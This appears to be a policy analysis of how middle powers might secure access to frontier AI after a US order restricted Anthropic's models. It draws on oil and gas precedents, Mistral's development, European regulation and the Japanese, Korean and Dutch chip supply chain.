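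Kazakhstan has tried to keep both suppliers. Its AI minister visited Washington in June to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat says in Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan was probably not reacting to the Anthropic order, because governments usually prepare such memberships over months. The US State Department now says that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantive part in a rival initiative. That position would make this kind of hedging harder.

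*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), first published by Chatham House in February, accepts that aligning with a superpower gives a country speed and stability, but warns of disruption if relations sour. The June order went beyond what the paper had warned of. It covered Japanese and French users as fully as any others, only days after organisations in their countries had received invitations, and it had nothing to do with relations with Tokyo or Paris. A state can manage its relations with Washington, but it has little influence over whether somebody finds a jailbreak.

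Private customers can hedge more simply, by running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. In GZERO Media's *What is the “AI race” anyway?*, Heather West, who leads technology research at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says some people now worry that the US government will suddenly impose export controls again. She calls this another argument for using the Chinese models, which she estimates are four to eight months behind the American frontier. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judged that they were already good enough for most business uses, at a fraction of the price.

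### How importers of oil and gas protected themselves

The International Energy Agency (IEA) defines energy security as the uninterrupted availability of energy sources at an affordable price. An importer can therefore be insecure even when fuel is cheap, if someone else can cut off its supply. A comparable definition for AI would be uninterrupted access, at an affordable price, to models good enough for a country's needs.

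In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The embargo against the United States lasted until March 1974. Oil companies diverted tankers from elsewhere to the embargoed countries, so the shortage and higher prices spread to nearly all importers, including countries the producers had not meant to punish.

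Importers responded in three ways. In November 1974 sixteen of them founded the IEA, whose members agreed to share oil in a severe shortage and to hold emergency stocks. Members that are net importers must now hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of imports. Importers also bought more oil from producers outside OPEC, such as Norway and Mexico, and some replaced imported oil with energy they controlled.

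France went furthest. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large programme of nuclear power stations in March 1974, and the nuclear share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990. France did not join the IEA until 1992. Its nuclear programme was less national than it looked, because the main reactor design was licensed from the American company Westinghouse and France has long imported its uranium.

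In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it cut pipeline deliveries in stages, even to buyers with long-term contracts, and by September it had stopped most of the flow. The wholesale price of gas briefly passed €300 a megawatt-hour in August, compared with about €20 in an ordinary year.

European governments filled their gas stores before the winter and bought more gas from Norway and the United States. Germany opened its first liquefied gas terminal in December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion. Consumers cut their use by nearly a fifth. Russia's share of imports fell to about 15 percent in 2023, but the replacement gas cost more and Europe's heavy industry suffered. Governments accepted the higher prices and the harm to industry because they no longer trusted Russia as a supplier.

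A country can draw on its stocks within days and find a new supplier within months, but France needed about fifteen years to replace oil and coal in its power stations.

### Stored models

Stored open weights are the AI counterpart of emergency oil stocks. They cost very little to keep and, unlike oil, are not used up.

However, while oil from 1980 would still burn as well in 2026, a stored model goes out of date if the leaders keep improving theirs, whether or not anyone uses it.

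An oil importer can also store exactly what it buys. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their frontier models, so nobody abroad could have stored a copy of Fable 5 for an emergency. Customers can store only open models, which are less capable. Chatham House points out that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama may still be a form of dependence. The developers of these models decide whether to release new ones.

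### Several suppliers

A company can switch AI providers much faster than Germany could build a gas terminal. Switching mostly means changing software, although National Law Review advised companies in June to look for internal tools, customer systems and automated agents that might call a restricted model unnoticed.

The best alternative to one American frontier developer is usually another, and both are subject to the same government. Anthropic and OpenAI were under restrictions at the same time in June. For a foreign customer, using OpenAI as well as Anthropic was therefore a little like adding a second Russian pipeline. In 2022, by contrast, Europe could turn to Norway, the United States and Qatar for gas, and their governments were not acting together with Moscow.

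The only comparable alternative to US models today is Chinese, and a joint restriction would remove it. Third countries could then only use old models or build new ones, so they would have a much stronger reason to build than the June order gave them.

### National models and data centres

National production covers two purchases that governments often announce together, a model trained by domestic engineers and a data centre on national territory. The data centre can run any model, including a foreign one with open weights. It probably gives more protection for the money, because stored models are useless without machines to run them.

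A national model may begin with somebody else's design, as French reactors did. A Ukrainian contributor to a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says his country chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its sovereign language model because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". Google could not withdraw Ukraine's copy, though it could decline to publish a successor.

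The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on chips, which are still imported. Several countries sell uranium, and a buyer can store enough for years of operation. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and newer chips quickly surpass stored ones. But losing chip supplies takes effect slowly. A country would notice the loss of a hosted model in minutes and the loss of oil imports within weeks. If it lost its chip imports, its existing data centres would keep running for several years, while its ability to train larger models fell behind.

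Data centres also need a lot of electricity, and Chatham House sees cheap, reliable energy as a new advantage for some middle powers. Countries that worked for decades to secure their fuel may already have part of what they need to secure their AI supply.

### When a state would pay for insurance

A state may sensibly pay for AI capacity that is worse and more expensive than what it can import, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The capacity pays off when the supplier refuses to sell. In simplified form, a government should build if

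q × d × r × P > K

Here q is the chance in any year that a refusal begins, and d is how long it lasts, in years. P is the yearly value to the country of having frontier models instead of the best open or cheap ones, which Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium". K is the yearly cost of national capacity, minus what the country would have spent on AI anyway, and r is the fraction of the loss that this capacity would offset.

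As an illustration, suppose the frontier premium is worth $50 billion a year to a large economy, and a national programme costing an extra $5 billion a year could replace half of it.

| Length of the refusal | Loss that the national programme would prevent | Yearly chance of refusal at which the programme pays |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $1.3 billion | Never (it would take almost four refusals a year) |
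| 3 months | $6.25 billion | 80% |
| 1 year | $25 billion | 20% |
| 5 years | $125 billion | 4% |

The June cut-off gives governments a reason to build only if it persuaded them that a much longer refusal was possible, since a repeat of June would not justify the programme. A government that had put the chance of a year without access at 5 percent would have been right not to build. If it now puts the chance at 25 percent, it should build, even though it is no richer and its engineers are no better.

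The calculation omits several factors. Governments will often pay far more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, particularly when the armed forces or hospitals depend on the supply. A national programme also trains engineers and may produce something worth selling. In the other direction, ministers tend to overstate r because they compare their future model with today's frontier.

### How insurance adds to the outsiders

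A government might build a data centre only to protect itself if foreign AI suppliers refuse to serve it, but the same machines can train models and serve foreign customers. In the OPEC comparison, that government joins the competitive fringe, the producers outside the cartel. Under a cap, the US and China would have to persuade one more government to accept inspection.

Threatening to deny countries access can therefore lead more of them to build their own frontier AI, though the threat is meant to hold them back. If Washington and Beijing also withhold chips, they slow the countries already building but convince other governments that the risk of being cut off is real.

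This process has limits. Most states cannot afford the premium at any plausible q, and many that can would find it cheaper to stay on good terms with a supplier. Denial also works for a while, because alternatives take years to build. France's energy supply was hardly more secure in 1975 than in 1973, though it was far more secure by 1990.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a state gains by building depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe four scenarios, based on whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the frontier premium is large or small. They call these Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. They add that the two variables are related, because heavy spending on compute can both speed up progress and widen the lead. The world may move from one scenario to another.

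Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a few develop systems that others cannot copy and learn to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China. It then has the motive and the ability to restrict access to the best models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the beginnings of such a regime in the June episode and expect tighter restrictions if models gain stronger military and cyber capabilities. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would not.

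Even there, they don't recommend that every country build its own frontier model. They think the best option for some middle powers may be a position in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future. In the formula, leverage lowers q, the chance of refusal, and a national model raises r, the share of the loss it would recover. If the frontier moves fast enough, r stays small however much a country spends.

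If the premium is small, a refusal does little harm, because open models are nearly as good. A country then needs domestic machines and people who can use them well, and has little reason to pay for a frontier model. The case for national training is strongest when the premium is large but progress is slow, because frontier models are then worth a lot and a builder has time to catch up before its work is obsolete.

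A capability cap would push the world towards that last combination. The two leading powers would stop advancing, and if they also banned open-weight releases and withheld their models from outsiders, the premium would stay large and other countries would have good conditions to build their own models. Selling everything below the cap on reliable terms would remove much of the reason to build them.

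An access restriction without a cap resembles Chokepoint World instead. In that scenario, outsiders have more to fear but less chance of catching up. AI's importance might also make a joint restriction less likely, since the United States would be far ahead and would need Chinese cooperation less.

### The case against trying to be self-sufficient

Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 that middle powers should not try to reproduce the whole chain of AI production, which almost no country can do alone. American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No coalition of middle powers can match that spending, and scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change the strategic position. Brookings recommends that middle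 powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price.

oiip, an Austrian foreign policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of production, however much it spends. States can choose only between forms of "managed dependency". Its authors also think that AI which is good enough for most strategic purposes is available without a domestic frontier developer, because open models have repeatedly closed the gap within months. In RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the American research organisation expects rapid progress to frustrate countries that seek autonomy, and to widen their gap with the great powers. But it also expects leading powers to go on depending on foreign resources and other states.

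The energy comparison supports most of this. France never became self-sufficient in energy, nor did the rest of Europe after 2022, but both became harder to coerce, which required much less. A middle power could aim, for example, to keep its hospitals, ministries and banks running if it lost access to foreign AI for a year, without trying to build frontier models itself.

Some analysts think that this modest aim misses the danger. Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes how a country that considers frontier AI essential and the United States unreliable would conclude that it needs its own frontier AI at almost any cost. Leicht has disputed the premises of this argument but not its logic, and he writes that the evidence keeps moving towards the worst case. In that case, he argues, a country that wants sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". In an interview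 that Reed published, Leicht estimated that a joint effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years.

The economic objections to national programmes are less reassuring when applied to a cap, because a programme that loses money, attracts no customers and disappoints its government could still exceed the limit once.

### Whether assured access would remove the motive

A government that felt sure of its supply of frontier AI would have much less reason to insure against losing it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues for importing frontier systems, and he has helped write a proposal for an American programme to sell them to allies. On this view, Washington could keep other countries from building frontier AI by being a dependable seller. The United States did something similar with its nuclear guarantees to South Korea and Taiwan.

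Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers could obtain such assurance by hosting secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, by using the models so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, or by buying shares in the companies. All of these give the developer a reason to keep supplying foreigners. In June, however, the developer did not make the decision to cut off access. After one letter, Anthropic switched off a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune described the threat of another shutdown as a risk to that sale. A foreign data centre would have offered no legal protection either, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were.

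Washington would therefore have to bind itself. A law could limit the grounds for a refusal or guarantee a long notice period. Anthropic has called for a transparent statutory process to block unsafe models. A year's notice would give customers time to move to another model, but it would not work for a flaw the government thought urgent. The closest equivalent to an oil reserve would be a sealed copy of a frontier model in the customer's country, which the customer could open only if supply stopped. The copy would protect a bank or a hospital well, but Washington would have to trust the host not to open it early.

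## Europe

The best European AI model is well behind the best American ones, but Europe already has enough chips to exceed the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty many times over. A US-China limit would force European governments to choose between two things they want, international limits on dangerous AI and European models that no foreign government can switch off.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral AI, a Paris company that three French researchers founded in 2023, is widely seen as the only globally competitive AI laboratory in the EU, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). Forbes Croatia's *Kako je francuski Mistral mimo Amerike uspio izgraditi AI carstvo* reports that the founders had worked in the Paris offices of leading American laboratories. On 6 October 2026 the company offered a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the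 month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them at each step, so it costs much less to run than its size suggests. A company can run it on eight graphics processors. Mistral trained the previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, and t3n gives a figure of 3,800 for Large 4.

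Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral says 38 is the highest score of any Western open-weight model, though its documentation puts Chinese open models ahead. Mistral was already behind in April, when its best model would have lost to a version of Claude nine months older on one popular benchmark, according to Forbes Croatia.

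Mistral Large 4 could still weaken an access restriction. Anyone who sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate licence from Mistral, but any company can download it, retrain it and use it commercially. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier. It says Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about such attacks, but a user with the weights can train those refusals away. Even if Washington and Beijing restricted access to keep hacking tools from criminals, neither would have authority over the next release of this kind.

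Mistral's Large 4 probably took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 3,800 H100 chips would pass their treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in three days, 10^25 in about a month, and California's frontier threshold of 10^26 in about ten months. These times could be wrong by a factor of two either way, because Mistral's chips may be faster and real training runs often achieve only about half a chip's rated speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 carries systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not state how Large 4 is classified.

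### Mistral's revenue, owners and suppliers

Mistral's annualized revenue was more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and about 60 percent of it came from Europe, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. By September the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by year-end, its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

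That month Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, nearly twice its valuation a year earlier. In June the data company PitchBook had put Mistral's total funding at about $4 billion, compared with $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*.

The new money came from several continents. Samsung led the round with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the American firm PSG Equity. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock invested for the first time. Pulse 2.0's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion Series D At More Than €21 Billion Valuation* lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance, ASML, Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia among the existing shareholders that took part. Microsoft, also a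 shareholder, did not join the round.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in February that his company offered "models, software and compute that is fully independent from U.S. players", according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. That was an exaggeration, since Mistral's data centres use Nvidia chips and some of its services ran on American companies' servers. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, acknowledged that Europe depends heavily on AI chips from a few American companies and has limited ability to design or make its own, according to UA.News' *Virkkunen urges trusted AI chip partnerships*.

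Mensch also said in February that building data centres only for American cloud companies does a country little good. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, as CNA's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* reports. Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's newest chips and use the same platform to train models and serve customers, according to Microsoft (2026). The deal gives Microsoft capacity it needs and helps a European competitor grow. Washington could stop that growth by refusing to license more chips, but it could not easily control the chips already in France.

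### Data centres that exist and data centres on paper

Germany and Britain each already have a public supercomputer running for AI research. Most of Europe's bigger projects are at an earlier stage. The details of Mistral's French site come from IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026), and those of its Swedish site from The Decoder.

| Project | Stage | Size | Money |
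|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer, Jülich, Germany | Running since 2025 | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €500 million |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, Britain | Running since 2025 | 5,448 Nvidia chips | £225 million |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Still a project in July 2026 | 13,800 Nvidia chips, 44 megawatts | $830 million of debt |
| Mistral, Sweden | Due to open in 2027 | 23 megawatts | €1.2 billion |
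| EU "gigafactories" | Still a plan in June 2026 | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips | €20 billion fund |

Mistral aims to have 1,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, about 15 times the combined power of its two sites. In 2025 it also announced a campus of up to 1,400 megawatts at Fouju, near Paris, with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investment fund MGX. That year Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, much of it from abroad. These are still plans, and foreign investors would own some of the data centres.

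Europe could break a low cap without most of this. JUPITER's chips are comparable to H100s, and at half their rated speed they would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. But scientists across Europe share the machine, and no single project is likely to get all of it. Mistral has fewer chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but they are more than twice as fast, so a run of that size would take two or three months there. A cap at the frontier would be harder to exceed. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and a run of that size would take about a year at the French site.

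If Mistral meets its 2030 target, its power supply will more than double each year, and its compute will grow even faster because newer chips do more with each watt. For lack of a better measure, its compute shortfall can be assumed to match the 40-fold gap between its funding and Anthropic's in June. If its compute doubles each year and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, Mistral would reach a frozen frontier in about two years. If the US cut off chip sales to Europe on the day the cap began, catching up would take a little over three years. Funding is a poor measure of compute, and American companies spend much of their money on serving customers, so the real shortfall in training compute could be smaller.

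Inspectors would also have trouble telling a training site from an ordinary data center. Mistral plans to serve customers during the day and train new models on the same chips at night, according to The Decoder.

Electricity is unlikely to hold France back. Thanks mainly to its nuclear power stations, France exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, an average of about 10,000 megawatts. Meeting Mistral's entire target for 2030 would take a tenth of that. The surplus could disappear, as it did in 2022, when corrosion closed many reactors and France became a net importer for the first time in over forty years. Even so, a French developer with chips and money would probably get power sooner than an American one waiting years for a grid connection.

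### Armies as customers

Mistral sells to manufacturers, banks and defence buyers, including the French armed forces. Its July agreement with Microsoft lets organisations run Mistral's models on machines with no internet connection, which suits military networks.

Defence spending could bring Mistral far more money than it has now. In 2025 NATO members promised to raise core military spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035. EU governments spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency. One percent of that would be €3.4 billion a year, more than Mistral raised in its largest funding round. Armies also have the most to lose if a foreign supplier switches off a model, and they may keep paying for a domestic one that loses money commercially.

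The EU's AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore support a cap but have no authority over a model trained for the French army, so France would have to accept the cap separately. France refused to join the 1963 nuclear test ban because it wanted an independent deterrent, and a French president might view a military AI model the same way.

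However, much of what armies want from AI, such as translation or sorting intelligence reports, does not need a frontier model. A European defence ministry might therefore buy a great deal of AI without paying for a training run that exceeded a cap.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind shows how a country can have frontier researchers without a frontier developer of its own. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and the entrepreneur Christopher Ahlberg argue that DeepMind's talent now serves American priorities, and that Washington could apply US export controls there in an emergency.

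They argue that Britain has the elite researchers that sovereign AI requires but not enough energy or capital, and that continental Europe should have all three but has struggled to keep its best people.

The June order to Anthropic made the point about export controls more concrete because it covered foreign employees. If Washington issued the same order to Google, researchers in London could lose access to models they had helped to build.

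A cap would bind DeepMind through its American owner, Google, and Britain could add its own law, but neither would stop staff from leaving. A cap would make frontier work at Google less interesting, and some researchers might prefer a European employer that was still trying to catch up. Arthur Mensch, for example, left DeepMind to co-found Mistral. British founders would have a harder start than he did, because electricity is more expensive in Britain than in France and British investors have been slower to put billions into one company. They could raise money abroad or move to another country.

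Britain has public programmes to build on. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an index of government projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists it among a handful of places with operational programmes in all of computing, models and data. The index also counted 13 new European projects in the first half of 2026, and found that every national model trained from scratch was far behind the frontier.

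### A regulator that might welcome a cap

The EU is the most likely of the third parties to accept a cap on safety grounds. It already regulates general-purpose models according to their training compute, and has officials to enforce the rules. According to an Armenian news report, Virkkunen said in late September that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition. The EU had just backed a Finnish and Norwegian plan, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety.

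France tried a smaller step within the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted a body that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States declined to join a statement with the other six members, and an American official objected to the bureaucracy the plan might create, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). France planned to try again in December.

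The same governments are also trying to build AI faster. EU leaders discussed both aims at a summit in Dublin in November, where they heard from Mensch and from Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has warned that AI could escape human control (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). At a summit in Paris on 2 December, Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, and eight large companies promised joint projects. UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) reports that the projects had no budgets or timetables yet.

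Finland's president signed the Paris declaration about ten weeks after his country helped launch the plan for a safety body. The two positions are compatible as long as no limit exists. Under a cap at the American frontier, Europe could keep building until it reached the limit. This might even suit Europe, because those ahead of it could not advance further. A cap as low as the MIRI ceiling would immediately end Mistral's business of training large models, and only a government very frightened of superintelligence would accept that.

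European governments would also care who enforced the rule. The Paris declaration, reproduced in CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, commits its six national leaders to keeping control over the regulation of companies in their own jurisdictions. American and Chinese inspectors at Bruyères-le-Châtel would be hard to reconcile with that promise. European governments would accept a cap much more readily if the EU had helped write it and European officials enforced it through the AI Act.

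### What European governments have said about the two powers

European governments do not appear to have taken a public position on a US-China limit made without them. The closest statement came from European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen at the Paris summit. She said that Washington and Beijing had both limited access to advanced technology during the previous year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). She concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. She was describing separate restrictions, but a joint one would strengthen her argument.

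When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, Europe first responded by asking for access. At that month's G7 summit, von der Leyen said European access to the best models was in both sides' interest, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

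By November some EU governments were more wary of American offers and objected to Washington's plan to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, partly because they feared losing their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). An access restriction that treated Europe as a trusted partner would probably divide these governments. Some would accept reliable access and spend less on building their own AI, while others, most likely France, would want both access and their own AI.

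### Whether European sovereignty is an illusion

A Chinese academic has argued that the EU's technological sovereignty may be an "illusion", because the United States and China dominate AI and middle powers will keep relying on one or the other. Wang (2026) reported the argument in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* on 12 June, hours before the order to Anthropic. The academic urged Beijing to use the opening Donald Trump had given it to make Chinese products "indispensable" to these countries.

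Mistral's dependence on Nvidia supports this view, as does the gap between 38 and 58 on the index. Mensch made a counterargument in February, though he was not answering the academic. He said that Mistral gives Europeans "leverage", meaning that a customer with a domestic alternative can bargain with American suppliers even if the alternative is worse. Bergqvist made a similar case in September, saying that politics had affected access to AI and that Europe needed its own provider.

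Switzerland already has a modest kind of AI sovereignty. Researchers there trained a model, Apertus, from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus is well below the frontier, so Ticino gave up general ability to keep control of its documents.

The academic's advice to Beijing is a reason not to join the US in restricting access to AI models. If China wants Europe to find its AI indispensable, it should sell Europeans its best models, especially when Washington is withholding American ones. Beijing would lose less of this influence under a cap, because Chinese companies could keep selling every model below the limit.

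## Japan, South Korea and the chip supply chain

Japan and South Korea build weaker models than the United States and China, but neither of those two leading countries can make the most advanced AI chips without suppliers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Washington and Beijing could use this supply chain to enforce a limit on frontier AI, because an outsider that cannot buy chips cannot train large models for long. But they would need several governments to cooperate, and the limit would restrain those governments too.

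### From silicon to a finished AI chip

An American company usually designs the chip. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, and three companies sell 74 percent of chip design software, according to Akimitsu.

Production starts with silicon wafers, polished discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. Five firms sell 90 percent of these wafers. The two largest, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are Japanese, and none of the five is American or Chinese. The factory coats each wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch the pattern and add new material. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times.

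The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and the largest maker of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Both kinds depend on Japanese suppliers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies and develops the photoresist for EUV. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are among the few companies that can make that photoresist. Lasertec makes machines that check EUV masks, the plates carrying the pattern, for defects.

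TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips at its plants in Taiwan. Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share comes from a 2021 study, and it is probably lower now because TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The largest supplier, South Korea's SK Hynix, has about 57 percent of the market. The market's concentration index of 4,174 implies that Samsung and the American company Micron hold about a fifth each, so South Korean firms supply nearly four-fifths of the world's HBM. TSMC usually joins the memory to the processor in the last step, advanced packaging.

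The next table gives Akimitsu's figures for the steps in which third-country firms matter most. They describe the markets of 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers in third countries | Market share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), with Taiwanese, German and South Korean firms | 90% for five firms | Not available |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 70% for five firms, three of them American | Not available |
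| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% for Taiwan | Not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 57% for the largest firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |

By comparison, the index is about 1,150 for the use of AI models and 1,410 for cloud computing, both below the US competition agencies' threshold of 1,800. These agencies cannot break up the more concentrated steps of the supply chain because most of the firms are abroad.

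When an essential input makes up only a small share of a product's cost, a supplier can do far more harm by refusing to sell it than by charging more. If the metal gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add about 0.9 percent to that cost, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip at all. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban in late 2025. Memory makes up a large part of an accelerator's cost, so its price matters too.

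### Whose consent enforcement would need

The United States claims the power to restrict some of these firms' exports without asking their governments. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's EUV machines, for example, use light sources developed in California. A dispute over a bill in Congress is the best current evidence of how allies react when Washington wants to use that power more widely.

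Senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling DUV machines to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If they refused, Washington would impose the limits itself. The bill could also stop ASML from servicing more than 300 of its machines already in China. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

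The Dutch government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If Congress passes it, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said it "doesn't add up" that the United States still lets its own companies sell some advanced AI chips to China.

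On 2 December Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Two days earlier the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and benefits from the quarrel, but much of the article's reporting came from Western news agencies.

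Under a US-China agreement, the Dutch would instead have to refuse chipmaking machines to countries outside it, and China could remain a customer. ASML would lose much less if the excluded buyers were small, so the Netherlands might agree quickly.

South Korea would have more to lose, at least under a cap on training. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, and a cap would remove one of the main reasons American and Chinese companies have to buy new chips. An access restriction would let them go on buying chips. The South Korean government could ask for compensation, guaranteed use of American models or a vote in the body that set the limit.

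South Korea would be bargaining from a stronger position than in 1976, when American pressure made it cancel a plutonium plant. It still relies on American protection, but American accelerators now rely on South Korean memory. Micron, an American company, would have to increase its output of high-bandwidth memory nearly fivefold to supply the whole market.

South Korea could also supply chips to a country outside the agreement, or end up outside it. Samsung is the only company that makes advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory and also does advanced packaging, so it could build most of an accelerator from a South Korean design. It would still need ASML's machines, Japanese materials and American equipment. Washington could withhold parts and maintenance for the American equipment, as it now wants the Netherlands to do for Dutch equipment in China.

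Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers against using their place in the supply chain as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It predicts that Washington would react even to a carefully framed joint effort, perhaps with licence conditions on processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts or trade measures against foreign chips. The advice is sound in ordinary times, but in negotiations over a permanent limit the suppliers might not need to threaten anything, because both sides would already know who makes the memory chips.

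### How soon an outsider could get round a chokepoint

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials that chip and display makers need. South Korean suppliers replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year, but factories kept buying the most advanced photoresist from Japanese companies. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode suggests that a capable country can replace some materials fairly quickly. It also shows that one American ally has already used a chokepoint against another over a matter unrelated to technology.

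Lithography machines take much longer to replace. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government withheld an export licence. By August 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on DUV machines, which is slower and more expensive. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. They gave 2028 as the official target for doing so and 2030 as a more realistic date. China therefore took about four years to find an inferior substitute and will probably take about ten to replace the EUV machine itself. Most other countries would take longer, because few have China's budget or home market.

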